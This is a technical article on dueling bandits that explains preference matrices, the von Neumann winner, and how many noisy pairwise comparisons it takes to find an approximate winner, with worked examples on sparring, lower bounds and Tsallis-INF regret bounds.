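# How many comparisons it takes to learn a von Neumann winner from noisy duels

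## Duels, preference matrices and the von Neumann winner

A von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that beats or ties every single option in pairwise comparison. The concept comes from the study of dueling bandits, a branch of machine learning in which a learner can only compare options two at a time, not score them individually. In the standard example, an engineer with several search ranking algorithms ("rankers") merges the results of two of them into one list and treats a user's clicks as a vote for one ranker over the other. Developers of language models collect the same kind of data when they ask a person which of two answers to a prompt is better. These votes are noisy and take time or money to collect, so it matters how many a learner needs.

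### Duels and margins

Take K options. In each round the learner picks two of them, a and b, and observes the winner of one noisy comparison, called a duel. The learner sees only who won. Behind the duel stands a fixed but unknown probability that a beats b, and the margin of a over b puts that probability on a scale where zero means an even match:

P(a,b) = 2·Pr(a beats b) − 1

An option that always wins has margin 1, and one that wins 55% of the time has margin 0.1. The preference matrix P is the K×K table of all the margins. A win for a is a loss for b, so the matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning P(b,a) = −P(a,b), and every option has margin zero against itself. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) uses this scale and assumes nothing else about the matrix. Much of the literature uses Pr − 1/2 instead, including the survey *Preference-based Online Learning with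 Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018). A gap of 0.05 in that notation is a margin of 0.1.

The smaller a margin is, the more duels it takes to learn its sign. Suppose the learner holds n duels between a and b and declares whichever option won more often to be the better one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the declaration is wrong with probability at most exp(−n·P(a,b)²/2), so 2·ln(1/δ)/P(a,b)² duels are enough to reduce that probability to δ. For δ = 0.05, this is about 600 duels at a margin of 0.1 and about 60,000 at a margin of 0.01. At a margin of exactly zero, no finite number of duels is enough. Most of the difficulty in finding an exact winner comes from this inverse-square dependence on the margin.

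### When no option is best

An option that beats every other option has an obvious claim to be the best. Social choice theorists, who study voting rules, call it the Condorcet winner, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician. Rock-paper-scissors has no Condorcet winner, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock.

Such cycles can arise even when each user's preferences are consistent. If a third of users rank three search engines A, B, C in that order, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A duel between any two engines, judged by a random user, therefore has a margin of 1/3. Zoghi (2017), in *Dueling Bandits for Online Ranker Evaluation*, says cycles turn up regularly in applications because rational users can together form a population with cyclic preferences.

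A player of rock-paper-scissors who chooses each move with probability one third cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. This idea carries over to any preference matrix. Let w be a probability distribution over the options, with w(a) the probability of choosing a. Then w is a von Neumann winner if

Σₐ w(a)·P(a,b) ≥ 0 for every option b.

In words, an option drawn at random from w wins a duel against any fixed b at least half the time. The weights need not be equal. Here is a lopsided version of the game, in which each entry is the margin of the row over the column:

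| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Paper | 0.1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Scissors | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

The von Neumann winner plays rock with probability 0.3, paper with 0.6 and scissors with 0.1. Against rock, for instance, it gains 0.6 × 0.1 from paper and loses 0.1 × 0.6 from scissors, for a net margin of zero. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Paper gets the largest weight, even though its only win is the narrowest, because it is the only option that beats rock.

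### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof treats the preference matrix as a game. One player chooses a distribution w, the other a distribution u, and the first player's payoff is the expected margin V(w,u) = Σ w(a)·u(b)·P(a,b), summed over all pairs. Whatever one player gains the other loses, so this is a zero-sum game. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in such a game it makes no difference who has to commit first:

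max_w min_u V(w,u) = min_u max_w V(w,u)

Call this common number v, the value of the game. Skew-symmetry gives V(w,u) = −V(u,w), and therefore

v = max_w min_u V(w,u) = max_w min_u [−V(u,w)] = −min_w max_u V(u,w) = −v.

The last step uses the theorem again, since min_w max_u V(u,w) is its right-hand side with u and w swapped. This gives v = −v, so v = 0. Some distribution w attains the maximum, and its payoff V(w,u) is at least zero against every u, including every u that puts all its probability on a single option, so w is by definition a von Neumann winner. The proof requires neither transitivity nor a hidden quality score behind the options.

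If there is a Condorcet winner c, it is the only von Neumann winner, because any mixture that gives weight to other options loses to c on average. A von Neumann winner w exactly ties every option in its support, the set of options that have positive probability under w, even when all the margins between different options are large. This is because V(w,w) is a weighted average of the margins of w against the options in its support, and it equals 0 by skew-symmetry. None of those margins is negative, so all of them must be zero.

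Social choice theorists had studied the von Neumann winner decades earlier under the name maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied it in 1984, using the majority margins of an electorate in place of duel margins. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) that maximal lotteries are almost always unique and can be computed efficiently by linear programming. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021) adds that there is exactly one when the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the concept to comparisons between AI models. In one of its illustrations, the English-language comparisons have a Condorcet winner, while the Spanish-language ones yield a mixture of more than one model. *REBEL* (2024), a paper on training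 language models, calls the concept the "minimax winner", the equilibrium towards which Nash learning from human feedback trains a model.

### The case for a new winner in 2015

Most earlier work on dueling bandits had assumed a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues thought this assumption too fragile, so they introduced the von Neumann winner. They tested the assumption on random subsets of 136 rankers from a Microsoft search dataset. Each ranker orders documents by a single feature, such as PageRank. A model of user behaviour simulated the comparisons by generating clicks on the rankers' merged lists, using expert judgements of which documents were relevant. The share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) gives more detail on the same experiment, which used 400,000 simulated comparisons for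 each pair of rankers and 10,000 random subsets of each size.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the user is simulated. Both papers used an "informational" click model, which imitates someone reading widely on a topic who keeps examining documents after finding a good one. Zoghi and colleagues report that the full set of 136 rankers does have a Condorcet winner under the two other usual models, one for a user looking for a specific page and one for an idealised user who inspects everything. *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (2013) had earlier tested 64 rankers and found that the chance of a Condorcet winner fell at first, then rose again as the subsets approached the full set. Dudík and colleagues preferred the informational model because they judged it more realistic, without basing that judgement on measurements of users.

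In elections, by contrast, Condorcet cycles are probably not widespread, according to a review of 37 empirical studies cited by Brandl and colleagues. They also cite simulations in which cycles become more common as the number of alternatives grows. With 15 voters and a standard spatial model of political preferences, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three alternatives and in 59% with fifty. A Condorcet winner may well exist when a learner faces a handful of options, but it is not safe to assume one among hundreds.

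Among more than a million preference matrices that Dudík and colleagues sampled from the search data, no von Neumann winner had more than five options in its support. The vast majority had one or three, and fewer than 0.03% had five.

Earlier definitions of a winner also work when there is no Condorcet winner. The Borda winner is the option with the best average margin against all the others, and the Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. Both can lose badly to a single rival. Dudík and colleagues construct a matrix of five options in which the fourth is both the Borda and the Copeland winner, but the first beats it 75% of the time. The von Neumann winner of that matrix assigns probability 1/3 to each of the first three options and none to the fourth.

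Their other complaint concerns clones, which are exact copies of an option. Suppose three options form a cycle and each beats every option outside it. All three are Copeland winners. If the first is duplicated, the option that beats it now beats two options in the cycle instead of one and becomes the sole Copeland winner, although nobody's preferences have changed. Borda has the same weakness. Rock is the Borda winner in the lopsided game above, but if three extra copies of paper are added, scissors becomes the winner because it beats all four copies. The von Neumann winner divides paper's 0.6 probability among the copies and leaves the probabilities of rock and scissors unchanged. This matters when a learner's options include many near-duplicates, as can easily happen when the options are machine-generated policies (rules for choosing).

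In the search data, Zoghi and colleagues found that the support of the von Neumann winner contained at least one Copeland winner in 99.94% of matrices, but contained the Borda winner in only 77.66%. On data like these, the main reason to prefer the von Neumann winner to a Copeland winner is its guarantee, since the two give such similar answers.

### Three goals for a learner

All of this assumes that the preference matrix is known. A learner has only duels to work from, and it could be given any of three goals.

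**Low regret.** Here every duel counts as it happens, as it does when real users see the search results under comparison. If the learner chooses the options xₜ and yₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max over b of ½·Σₜ [P(b,xₜ) + P(b,yₜ)],

the total margin by which the best fixed option, picked with hindsight, would have beaten the learner's choices. This is the definition Dudík and colleagues propose, and where a Condorcet winner exists it agrees with the older one up to a constant factor. A learner does well if its regret grows more slowly than T, for then the regret per round shrinks towards zero. Both choices count, so pairing a strong option with a weak one is expensive. A more lenient measure, which Hilgendorf (2018) studies in *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments*, charges only for the better of the two.

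**An ε-approximate winner.** The learner experiments freely, stops, and hands over a mixture w. What counts is the exploitability of w, the largest expected margin by which any single option beats it:

max over b of Σₐ w(a)·P(b,a) ≤ ε.

An ε-approximate winner therefore wins at least a fraction 1/2 − ε/2 of its duels against any option. It need not resemble the true winner. In the lopsided game, the true winner plays rock less than a third of the time, yet always playing rock has an exploitability of only 0.1, because paper is the one option that beats it, and by a small margin. Playing all three moves equally often is more exploitable, at about 0.17.

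**Identification.** The learner must name the exact winner w* and may be wrong with probability at most δ:

Pr(ŵ = w*) ≥ 1 − δ,

where ŵ is its answer. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study this task for a Condorcet winner, with a learner that chooses its pairs as it goes and decides for itself when to stop. For a mixed winner the requirement has to be looser. The weights depend on the margins, which no finite number of noisy duels reveals exactly, so the sensible target is the support of w*.

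For the last two goals, the quantity to minimize is the sample complexity, which is the number of duels the learner holds before it stops. Busa-Fekete and colleagues point out that every duel counts equally toward sample complexity, while the regret of a duel depends on which options were in it. A duel between two poor options might be informative, and so useful for identification, but still add a lot of regret.

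The error probability δ allows for the chance that the duels happen to favour the wrong option. The number of duels typically grows with ln(1/δ), so reducing the chance of error from 5% to 0.1% multiplies it by only about 2.3. A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ does not apply to the remaining runs of the algorithm, and some theorems bound the average number of duels instead.

A bound of O(K/ε²) duels means that a learner needs at most a constant times K/ε² duels, where the constant does not depend on K or ε. Doubling K doubles this bound, and halving ε quadruples it. The variant Õ(·) also omits logarithmic factors, and Ω(·) denotes a lower bound on the number of duels any learner needs. Because the constant is not specified, these bounds describe how the number of duels grows but are not enough to calculate how many duels to plan for.

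The three goals differ even when there are only two options, with a margin of 0.001 between them. For a tolerance of ε = 0.001, either option is acceptable, so the learner needs no duels. A learner who settles on the wrong option incurs 0.001 in regret per round, or 1,000 over a million rounds. Identifying the better option by the simple majority rule, with a 5% chance of error, takes about six million duels.

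A method for identifying the winner can also be used to keep regret low, and vice versa. If a learner can identify a Condorcet winner in N duels with error probability 1/T, it can then play that option against itself for the rest of T rounds. Each round adds at most 1 to the regret, and a mistake has probability 1/T and adds at most T, so the expected regret is at most about N + 1. With a near tie, N can be enormous, and the bound is then uninformative even though the regret itself may be small. Starting from a low-regret method is often better. Self-play algorithms keep regret low without ever identifying the winner, and the average of their play is an approximate winner.

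## Worst-case cost of a nearly unbeatable mixture

A learner can find an ε-approximate winner in two standard ways. It can estimate the margin of every pair of options and solve the estimated game, which takes on the order of K² log K/ε² duels. Or it can run two copies of a learning algorithm against each other and average their play, which takes on the order of K log K/ε² duels. Every method needs at least order K/ε² duels on some preference matrix, so self-play is close to the best possible when K is large. With only ten options, though, estimating every pair has the better proven guarantee.

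### Estimating every pair

The direct method is to hold n duels for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs, enter the observed margins in a table P̂, and compute a von Neumann winner ŵ of that table by linear programming. The observed margins differ somewhat from the true ones, so some option may beat ŵ in the true game, but the size of the errors in P̂ limits how much it can win by.

Suppose every entry of P̂ is within e of the true margin. The expected margin of a mixture w against an option b is a weighted average of entries, so replacing P by P̂ changes it by at most e. Write V(w,b) for this expected margin under the true matrix and V̂(w,b) for its value under the estimate. If P̂ is skew-symmetric, it is a valid preference matrix in its own right, and ŵ beats or ties every option in it. Therefore

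V(ŵ,b) ≥ V̂(ŵ,b) − e ≥ −e for every option b,

and the exploitability of ŵ is at most e.

The estimate may fail to be skew-symmetric if the learner uses separate duels for P(a,b) and P(b,a). The value of the estimated game can then fall below zero, but not below −e, because the true winner w* has V̂(w*,b) ≥ V(w*,b) − e ≥ −e. Since ŵ does at least as well as w* in the estimated game, V̂(ŵ,b) ≥ −e, and so V(ŵ,b) ≥ −2e. Dudík and colleagues prove this weaker bound of 2e. A learner can avoid the factor of two by replacing each entry P̂(a,b) with ½[P̂(a,b) − P̂(b,a)], which makes the table skew-symmetric and keeps its errors at most e.

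Take K = 10, a tolerance of ε = 0.1 and an error probability of δ = 0.05. If each duel counts as +1 or −1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of n duels misses the true margin by more than e with probability at most 2·exp(−n·e²/2). There are 45 pairs, and the probability that at least one of them misses is no more than the sum of the 45 separate probabilities (the union bound). The learner therefore needs

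45 · 2·exp(−n·0.1²/2) ≤ 0.05,

which gives n ≥ 200·ln(1,800), or about 1,500. That is 1,500 duels for each of 45 pairs, 67,500 in all. With the weaker bound of 2e, the learner would have to halve e, and the total would rise to 270,000.

For general K the same calculation gives K(K−1)·ln(K(K−1)/δ)/ε² duels, so doubling the number of options slightly more than quadruples the number of duels. Many of these duels can be useless. If two of the ten options beat the other eight by wide margins, the winner is whichever of the two beats the other, but the method still runs 42,000 duels on the 28 pairs among the other eight, which don't affect the answer. The algorithms in *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis, 2025) reduce this waste by dropping pairs once the data rule them out. They look only for equilibria in which neither player randomises, so they do not handle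 cycles.

### Sparring

*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) proposed a different approach, called sparring. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses one of K options in each round and then sees a numerical reward for that option alone. In sparring, the learner runs two copies of such an algorithm, labelled row and column here for convenience.

In each round, each copy chooses an option, and the learner holds a duel between the two choices. The copy whose option wins receives a reward of +1, and the other receives −1.

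Exp3, a widely used bandit algorithm, keeps a weight for every option and chooses each one with probability proportional to its weight, apart from a little uniform exploration. Suppose two copies of Exp3, called row and column, duel over ten options, with all weights equal at the start. Row draws option 3, column draws option 7, and option 3 wins. Row divides its reward of 1 by the probability of its choice, 0.1, to get 10, and multiplies the weight of option 3 by exp(10η), where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, the probability of option 3 rises from 10% to 10.9%. Column makes the opposite adjustment, and its probability of choosing option 7 falls to 9.1%. Each copy can make its update without observing which option the other chose.

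A copy observes a reward only for the option it chose, and the division corrects for this. An option with probability p receives a credit of r/p when the copy chooses it and 0 otherwise, so its expected credit is p·(r/p) = r, the reward it would have earned if chosen. One duel therefore gives each copy an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of the reward for each of the K options.

The algorithm must handle rewards that change over time, because each copy faces an opponent that is also learning. In rock-paper-scissors, paper earns a lot while the other copy favours rock, but loses once that copy has moved to scissors. Exp3's guarantee holds for any sequence of rewards, even one chosen by an adversary. Other popular algorithms, such as UCB, assume that each option has a fixed average reward. *Tsallis-INF* (2018) reports experiments in which the regret of such algorithms could grow almost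 linearly under the kind of shifting rewards that sparring produces. Partly because sparring did best in their experiments, Ailon and colleagues conjectured that it has low regret when preferences are fixed, but they did not prove it. Dudík and colleagues then proved a regret bound for arbitrary preference matrices.

### From low regret to a good mixture

A learner with low regret already has an approximate winner in its own history. Take the record of all T duels, pick a round at random, and play one of its two options at random. The expected margin of an option b against this mixture is

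(1/2T)·Σₜ [P(b,xₜ) + P(b,yₜ)].

The exploitability of the mixture is the largest of these values over all b, which by the definition of regret is the regret per round, R(T)/T. Once this is below ε, the mixture is an ε-approximate winner.

For sparring, R(T) follows from how well each copy does compared with the best fixed option it could have played against the other's choices:

R_row = max over b of Σₜ [P(b,yₜ) − P(xₜ,yₜ)]

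R_col = max over b of Σₜ [P(b,xₜ) − P(yₜ,xₜ)]

By skew-symmetry, P(xₜ,yₜ) and P(yₜ,xₜ) cancel when the two lines are added. What remains is at least 2R(T), since each line may use its own best b, while R(T) has to use the same b for both. Hence R(T) ≤ ½(R_row + R_col). If each copy's regret is at most C·√(KT ln K) for some constant C, then

exploitability ≤ R(T)/T ≤ C·√(K ln K/T),

which is at most ε once T ≥ C²·K ln K/ε².

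The learner can average the probability distributions from which the copies drew their options, rather than the options themselves, which removes some of the noise. *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* (Ito, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for zero-sum games in general: the combined exploitability of the two players' expected average strategies equals their combined regret per round.

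Averaging matters because in a cyclic game the copies' current strategies can keep circling, with more paper against rock and then more scissors against paper, while the average settles down. Guarantees for the current strategy are much weaker. Ito and colleagues cite one in which its error shrinks as T^(−1/6), compared with T^(−1/2) for the average. Reducing the error by a factor of ten therefore takes 100 times as many duels for the average and a million times as many for the current strategy.

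Sparring avoids learning all K² margins because exploitability depends on only K numbers, the expected margins of each option against the mixture. Each copy tracks how the K options do against the other copy's play. It soon plays the options that do badly only rarely, and the margins between those options can remain unknown.

For the same reason, checking a proposed mixture w takes few duels. The learner duels each option against random draws from w and records the largest observed margin. With K = 10, about 1,060 duels per option, or 10,600 in all, ensure with 95% probability that the true exploitability is at most 0.1 above that margin. A learner could therefore stop sparring before the theoretically recommended point and test the resulting mixture on fresh duels.

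### When sparring becomes cheaper

The number of duels that sparring needs depends on the constant C. Dudík and colleagues use Exp4.P, an algorithm related to Exp3 whose guarantee holds with high probability, not just on average. They quote a regret bound, on the scale of margins, of 12·√(KT ln(K/δ)) for choosing among K fixed options. The table uses this constant with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, splits δ equally between the two copies, and omits some smaller terms for sampling noise.

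| Number of options | Estimating every pair | Sparring, average of both copies | Sparring, average of one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67,500 | 860,000 | 3.5 million |
| 100 | 12.1 million | 11.9 million | 48 million |
| 1,000 | 1.7 billion | 150 million | 610 million |

Dudík and colleagues output the average of one copy. Its exploitability can be as large as (R_row + R_col)/T, twice the bound for the joint average, so it needs four times as many duels. On these figures, estimating every pair takes fewer duels until K reaches about 375, or about 100 if the learner averages both copies.

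The proofs require these numbers of duels, but sparring may well need fewer. *A Relative Exponential Weighing Algorithm for Adversarial Utility-based Dueling Bandits* (Gajane, Urvoy and Clérot, 2015) gives a sharper analysis of a special case in which each option has a numerical quality, the margin between two options is the difference in their qualities, and a comparison may also end in a tie. Its algorithm, REX3, has expected regret of at most 2·√(e·KT ln K), where e ≈ 2.718. By the conversion above, about 25,000 comparisons are enough for ten options and ε = 0.1. This figure is not directly comparable with 67,500, because the guarantee holds only on average and the assumption of a numerical quality rules out cycles. Still, it suggests that much of the gap in the table's first row comes from loose constants.

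REX3 also uses its data more fully than sparring does, because it draws both options from a single set of weights and updates two of them after each duel. In simulations based on search-engine data, Gajane and colleagues found that REX3 had lower regret than sparring with Exp3 on every dataset. Algorithms designed for fixed preferences did better than both in long runs, since they eventually stop exploring.

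### The same idea in games with known payoffs

The idea of solving a game from a small sample of its entries is older than dueling bandits. *A sublinear-time randomized approximation algorithm for matrix games* (Grigoriadis and Khachiyan, 1995) considers a payoff matrix that is known but too large to read in full. Its algorithm finds ε-optimal strategies for a game with m rows and n columns in about (m + n)·log(m + n)/ε² steps. For a fixed ε and a large matrix, this is far fewer than the mn entries.

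*Sublinear Optimization for Machine Learning* (2010) derives nearly the same result from two low-regret algorithms playing each other. Its method needs about log n/ε² iterations, each of which reads roughly a whole row and a whole column. A duel reveals only one noisy entry, so sparring needs about K times as many rounds, but the total amount of data is about the same.

This saving requires randomness. Fearnley and Savani (2013), in *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, prove that a deterministic algorithm must look up on the order of K² entries even to find a fairly rough equilibrium. In their proof, an adversary hides one column that wins against every row. It answers the algorithm's first several queries in each column as though that column were the hidden one. An algorithm that makes too few queries still has at least half of the columns as candidates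 and cannot put much weight on every one of them.

Noise makes sampling more attractive. When every query returns an exact payoff, reading the whole matrix takes K² queries whatever the tolerance ε, so a randomized method that needs K log K/ε² queries is worthwhile only if ε is larger than about √(log K/K). With duels, estimating each entry takes on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. Both methods then depend on ε in the same way, so sparring keeps its advantage for large K however small ε is.

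### Why K/ε² duels are unavoidable

No learner can do much better when K options all tie except for one hidden option c, which beats each of the others by a margin of 2ε. Against a mixture w, option c has an expected margin of 2ε·(1 − w(c)). An ε-approximate winner must therefore give c at least half of the probability, so the learner can reliably output one only if it finds c.

Suppose the learner runs N duels. Each duel involves two options, so the average option takes part in 2N/K duels, and at least half of the options take part in no more than 4N/K. The hidden option c could be any of these. Distinguishing a margin of 2ε from an even match takes on the order of 1/ε² duels. If 4N/K is below that order, the results look much as they would if every option were tied, and the learner has no good reason to favour c. So N must be at least of order K/ε².

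This also limits regret, because if a learner could keep its regret well below √(KT) on every matrix, its history would be an ε-approximate winner after fewer than K/ε² duels. Gajane and colleagues reach the √(KT) limit by another argument, which they credit to Ailon and colleagues. One could use a good dueling algorithm to play an ordinary bandit problem by trying both options it chooses and giving it the difference in their rewards, so the known lower bound for ordinary bandits also applies to duels.

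This limit differs from the bound for sparring with Exp3 only by a factor of log K, which the algorithm in *Tsallis-INF* removes. In *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022) find the same rate for a much larger class of games, including games like poker. When the players have A and B actions and each makes a single decision, the bound in this paper is about (A + B)/ε² plays, or 2K/ε² for duels, which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

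The hidden option in this example is a Condorcet winner. Cycles therefore don't explain why the worst case takes so many comparisons, and assuming that a Condorcet winner exists would not improve the rate.

### Borda winners cost more regret

Low regret is harder to achieve for the Borda winner, the option with the best average margin, than for the von Neumann winner, even though the Borda winner is always a single option. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) measures regret by how far the chosen options' Borda scores fall short of the best one. It proves that, with K options and T rounds, this regret must grow at least as fast as K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in the worst case, and it gives an algorithm that achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. When T grows by a factor of 1,000, T^(2/3) grows by a factor of 100, but √T by only about 32.

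The hard example divides the options into a strong half and a weak half. Options within the same half tie, and strong options beat weak ones 90% of the time. One strong option beats weak ones with a slightly higher probability, 0.9 + η, which makes it the Borda winner. Duels between strong options give no information about which one is the Borda winner, so the learner has to duel strong options against weak ones. Each such duel adds about 0.2 to the regret because the weak option has a low score.

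Finding the Borda winner this way takes on the order of K/η² duels and incurs a similar amount of regret. Settling for another strong option incurs regret on the order of η per round, or ηT in total. The regret is worst when these two amounts are equal, which happens at η of about (K/T)^(1/3), and it is then of order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For a learner seeking a von Neumann winner, the same matrix is easy. No option beats a strong one, so each strong option is a von Neumann winner by itself, and it doesn't matter which one does best against the weak half. The learner only has to tell strong from weak, and with a margin of 0.8, about ten duels are enough to decide a single comparison with 95% confidence. In sparring, a copy learns about its options from the same duels that determine its reward. Under Borda regret, these are different duels, because an option's score depends on how it does against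 opponents that the learner should avoid.

Saha and colleagues allow preferences to change from round to round, but their hard example uses one fixed matrix, so changing preferences do not cause the slower rate. *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits* (2023) also proves a T^(2/3) lower bound for fixed preferences, in a model that describes the options by numerical features.

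The difference disappears when regret does not count. A duel between an option and a random opponent gives an unbiased sample of the option's Borda score, so on the order of K log K/ε² duels are enough to find an option whose score is within ε of the best. Sparring takes the same order of duels to find an ε-approximate von Neumann winner.

### Why near ties do not raise the bounds

The worst-case bounds for the von Neumann winner depend on K, T, ε and δ, but not on any margin in the preference matrix. Margins far below ε can be ignored, and margins far above ε take only a few duels to detect. The hard example above sets the hidden option's margin at 2ε, which is just large enough to matter but still takes many duels to detect.

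A bound that ignores margins can be far higher than the number of duels an easy matrix needs. With ten options and ε = 0.01, K/ε² is 100,000. But if one option wins 90% of its duels against each of the others, about 150 duels are enough to confirm with 95% confidence that it beats all nine, which makes it the exact von Neumann winner.

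## Regret when the winner uses few options

The best guarantee that holds for every preference matrix is regret of order √(KT) over T rounds. On many matrices a learner can do better, because it can soon stop playing options that the von Neumann winner never uses. In the search data described earlier, no winner used more than five options. If the winner uses s = 3 of K = 100 options, replacing K by s reduces √(KT) by a factor of almost 6 and the number of duels needed to find an ε-approximate winner by a factor of about 33. Near ties make these reductions smaller, because the learner needs many duels to establish that the winner doesn't use an option.

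### Eliminating options outside the support

Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues (2016), in *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits*, proved the first bound of this kind that does not assume a Condorcet winner. Their algorithm, SPAR2 (short for "sparse sparring"), adds elimination to sparring. As Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe it, the learner does the following:

1. Treat all K options as candidates, and let two copies of Exp3 duel over them.
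2. Use the results to estimate the preference matrix, with a confidence interval around each estimate.
3. Remove an option once the intervals show that it cannot belong to the winner's support.
4. Continue sparring with the remaining candidates while the intervals narrow.

The test in step 3 has to concern the winner's support. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, analyse a simpler rule that removes an option as soon as it clearly loses to another remaining option. This rule is safe when there is a Condorcet winner, but in rock-paper-scissors it would remove options until only one was left, and one of the discarded options would beat the one that remained.

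Balsubramani and colleagues assume that the von Neumann winner is unique. If two options tie and both beat everything else, either option alone is a winner, and so is any mixture of the two, so there is no single support to find. Uniqueness guarantees that the winner beats every option outside its support by a positive margin, so enough duels will show that each of those options is outside it. Uniqueness also makes the support size s odd, because the margins within the support form a skew-symmetric matrix, whose rank is always even, and the winner is unique only if that rank is s − 1.

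Under this assumption, the regret of SPAR2 is at most

Õ(√(sT) + C(P)),

where C(P) depends on the preference matrix but not on T. It covers the cost of finding out which options to remove, so it is large when an option outside the support nearly ties with the winner. Even a learner who already knew the winner would need about 60,000 duels to confirm that it beats an option by a margin of 0.01. For large enough T the constant becomes negligible, but with near ties that can take a very long time.

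### Tsallis-INF

The 60,000 duels in this example would add little regret, because each play of an option that loses by only 0.01 adds very little. In general, detecting a margin of Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² duels, and if each adds about Δ to the regret, the total is only about 1/Δ. Ito and colleagues prove a bound with this better dependence on Δ for a simpler method, in which both sides of the sparring run an algorithm called Tsallis-INF. The method never eliminates an option and needs no confidence intervals.

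Each copy keeps a running total L(i) of the estimated losses of every option i. In round t it chooses the probability distribution p that minimises

Σᵢ L(i)·p(i) − (2/η)·Σᵢ √p(i), with learning rate η = 1/(2√t).

The first sum favours options with low losses. The second favours spreading the probability, and its weight relative to the accumulated losses shrinks over time. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

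p(i) = 4t/(L(i) + λ)²,

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

After a duel with result r, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the copy adds (1 − r)/p(i) to the total of the option i it played. (Ito and colleagues also subtract 1 from every total, which does not affect the probabilities.) A win therefore adds nothing, and a loss adds 2/p(i). Suppose ten options are still equally likely after 100 rounds and the copy loses with option 3. Option 3's total rises by 20, and its probability falls from 10% to about 6%.

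In Exp3, an option's probability falls exponentially as its losses accumulate. Here it falls only as an inverse square, which produces the 1/Δ dependence. If an option does worse than the best one by Δ per round, the gap between their totals is about tΔ after t rounds, so the option's probability is about 4/(tΔ²). Adding this up over T rounds gives about 4·ln T/Δ² plays. Each play adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 4·ln T/Δ.

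### How the support size enters the bound

That calculation assumes fixed rewards, but in sparring the rewards shift as the other copy learns. The theorem of Ito and colleagues deals with this and covers any zero-sum game. For a game whose equilibrium strategies have supports of sizes |I| and |J|, it bounds each player's regret by a term of order √((|I| + |J| − 2)·T) plus a logarithmic term for each player's unused actions. In a dueling problem both players have the same set of equilibrium strategies, the von Neumann winners, so |I| = |J| = s. Let Δ(i) be the margin by which the winner w beats option i:

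Δ(i) = Σₐ w(a)·P(a,i), and ω = Σ 1/Δ(i) over all options i outside the support.

The bound then becomes

R(T) = O(√((s − 1)·T) + ω·log(KT/ω²)),

where the logarithm is to base 2 and counts as 1 if it is smaller. R(T) here is the expected regret against any option fixed in advance. The winner need not be unique. If there are several, s and ω refer to one with the largest possible support.

The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on the same quantity. Let R be the sum of the two copies' expected regrets, which is at least 2R(T), and let pₜ(i) and qₜ(i) be the probabilities with which they choose option i in round t. A general property of Tsallis-INF is that, for some constant C,

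R ≤ C·Σₜ (1/√t)·Σᵢ [√pₜ(i) + √qₜ(i)],

where the inner sum may leave out any one option. On the other hand, R is at least the regret measured against the winner. By skew-symmetry, the margins between the two copies cancel, which leaves

R ≥ Σₜ Σᵢ Δ(i)·[pₜ(i) + qₜ(i)].

Doubling the upper bound and subtracting the lower one gives another upper bound on R. In it, an option outside the support contributes, for each copy and round,

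2C·√(pₜ(i)/t) − Δ(i)·pₜ(i) ≤ C²/(Δ(i)·t),

whatever pₜ(i) is. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about ln T, so the option adds about C²·ln T/Δ(i) per copy.

Options in the support have Δ(i) = 0, so there is nothing to subtract for them. If one of them is left out of the sum, the square roots of the other s − 1 probabilities add up to at most √(s − 1). The sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T. Together, these bounds give the √((s − 1)·T) term.

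Dividing the regret by T gives the exploitability of the average play, so an ε-approximate winner takes on the order of (s − 1)/ε² + ω/ε duels, up to logarithms. Suppose K = 100, s = 3 and the winner beats each of the other 97 options by 0.2. With ε = 0.001 and all constants set to 1, the formula gives about 10 million duels, compared with 100 million for K/ε². The formula also agrees with the earlier lower bound, whose hard example has a hidden Condorcet winner that beats every other option by 2ε. There ω is about K/(2ε), so ω/ε is again of order K/ε².

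### What a near tie does

A single near tie can account for most of ω. The table continues the example with 100 options and a support of three, over T = 100 million rounds. The winner beats 96 of the 97 outside options by 0.2, and its margin over the last one varies. Constants are again set to 1, so the figures are comparable only with each other and with √(KT), which is 100,000.

| Margin over the closest option | ω | Logarithmic term | Total with √((s − 1)·T) |
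|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 485 | 7,500 | 21,600 |
| 0.001 | 1,480 | 18,000 | 32,100 |
| 0.0001 | 10,480 | 68,000 | 82,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,480 | 100,000 | 115,000 |

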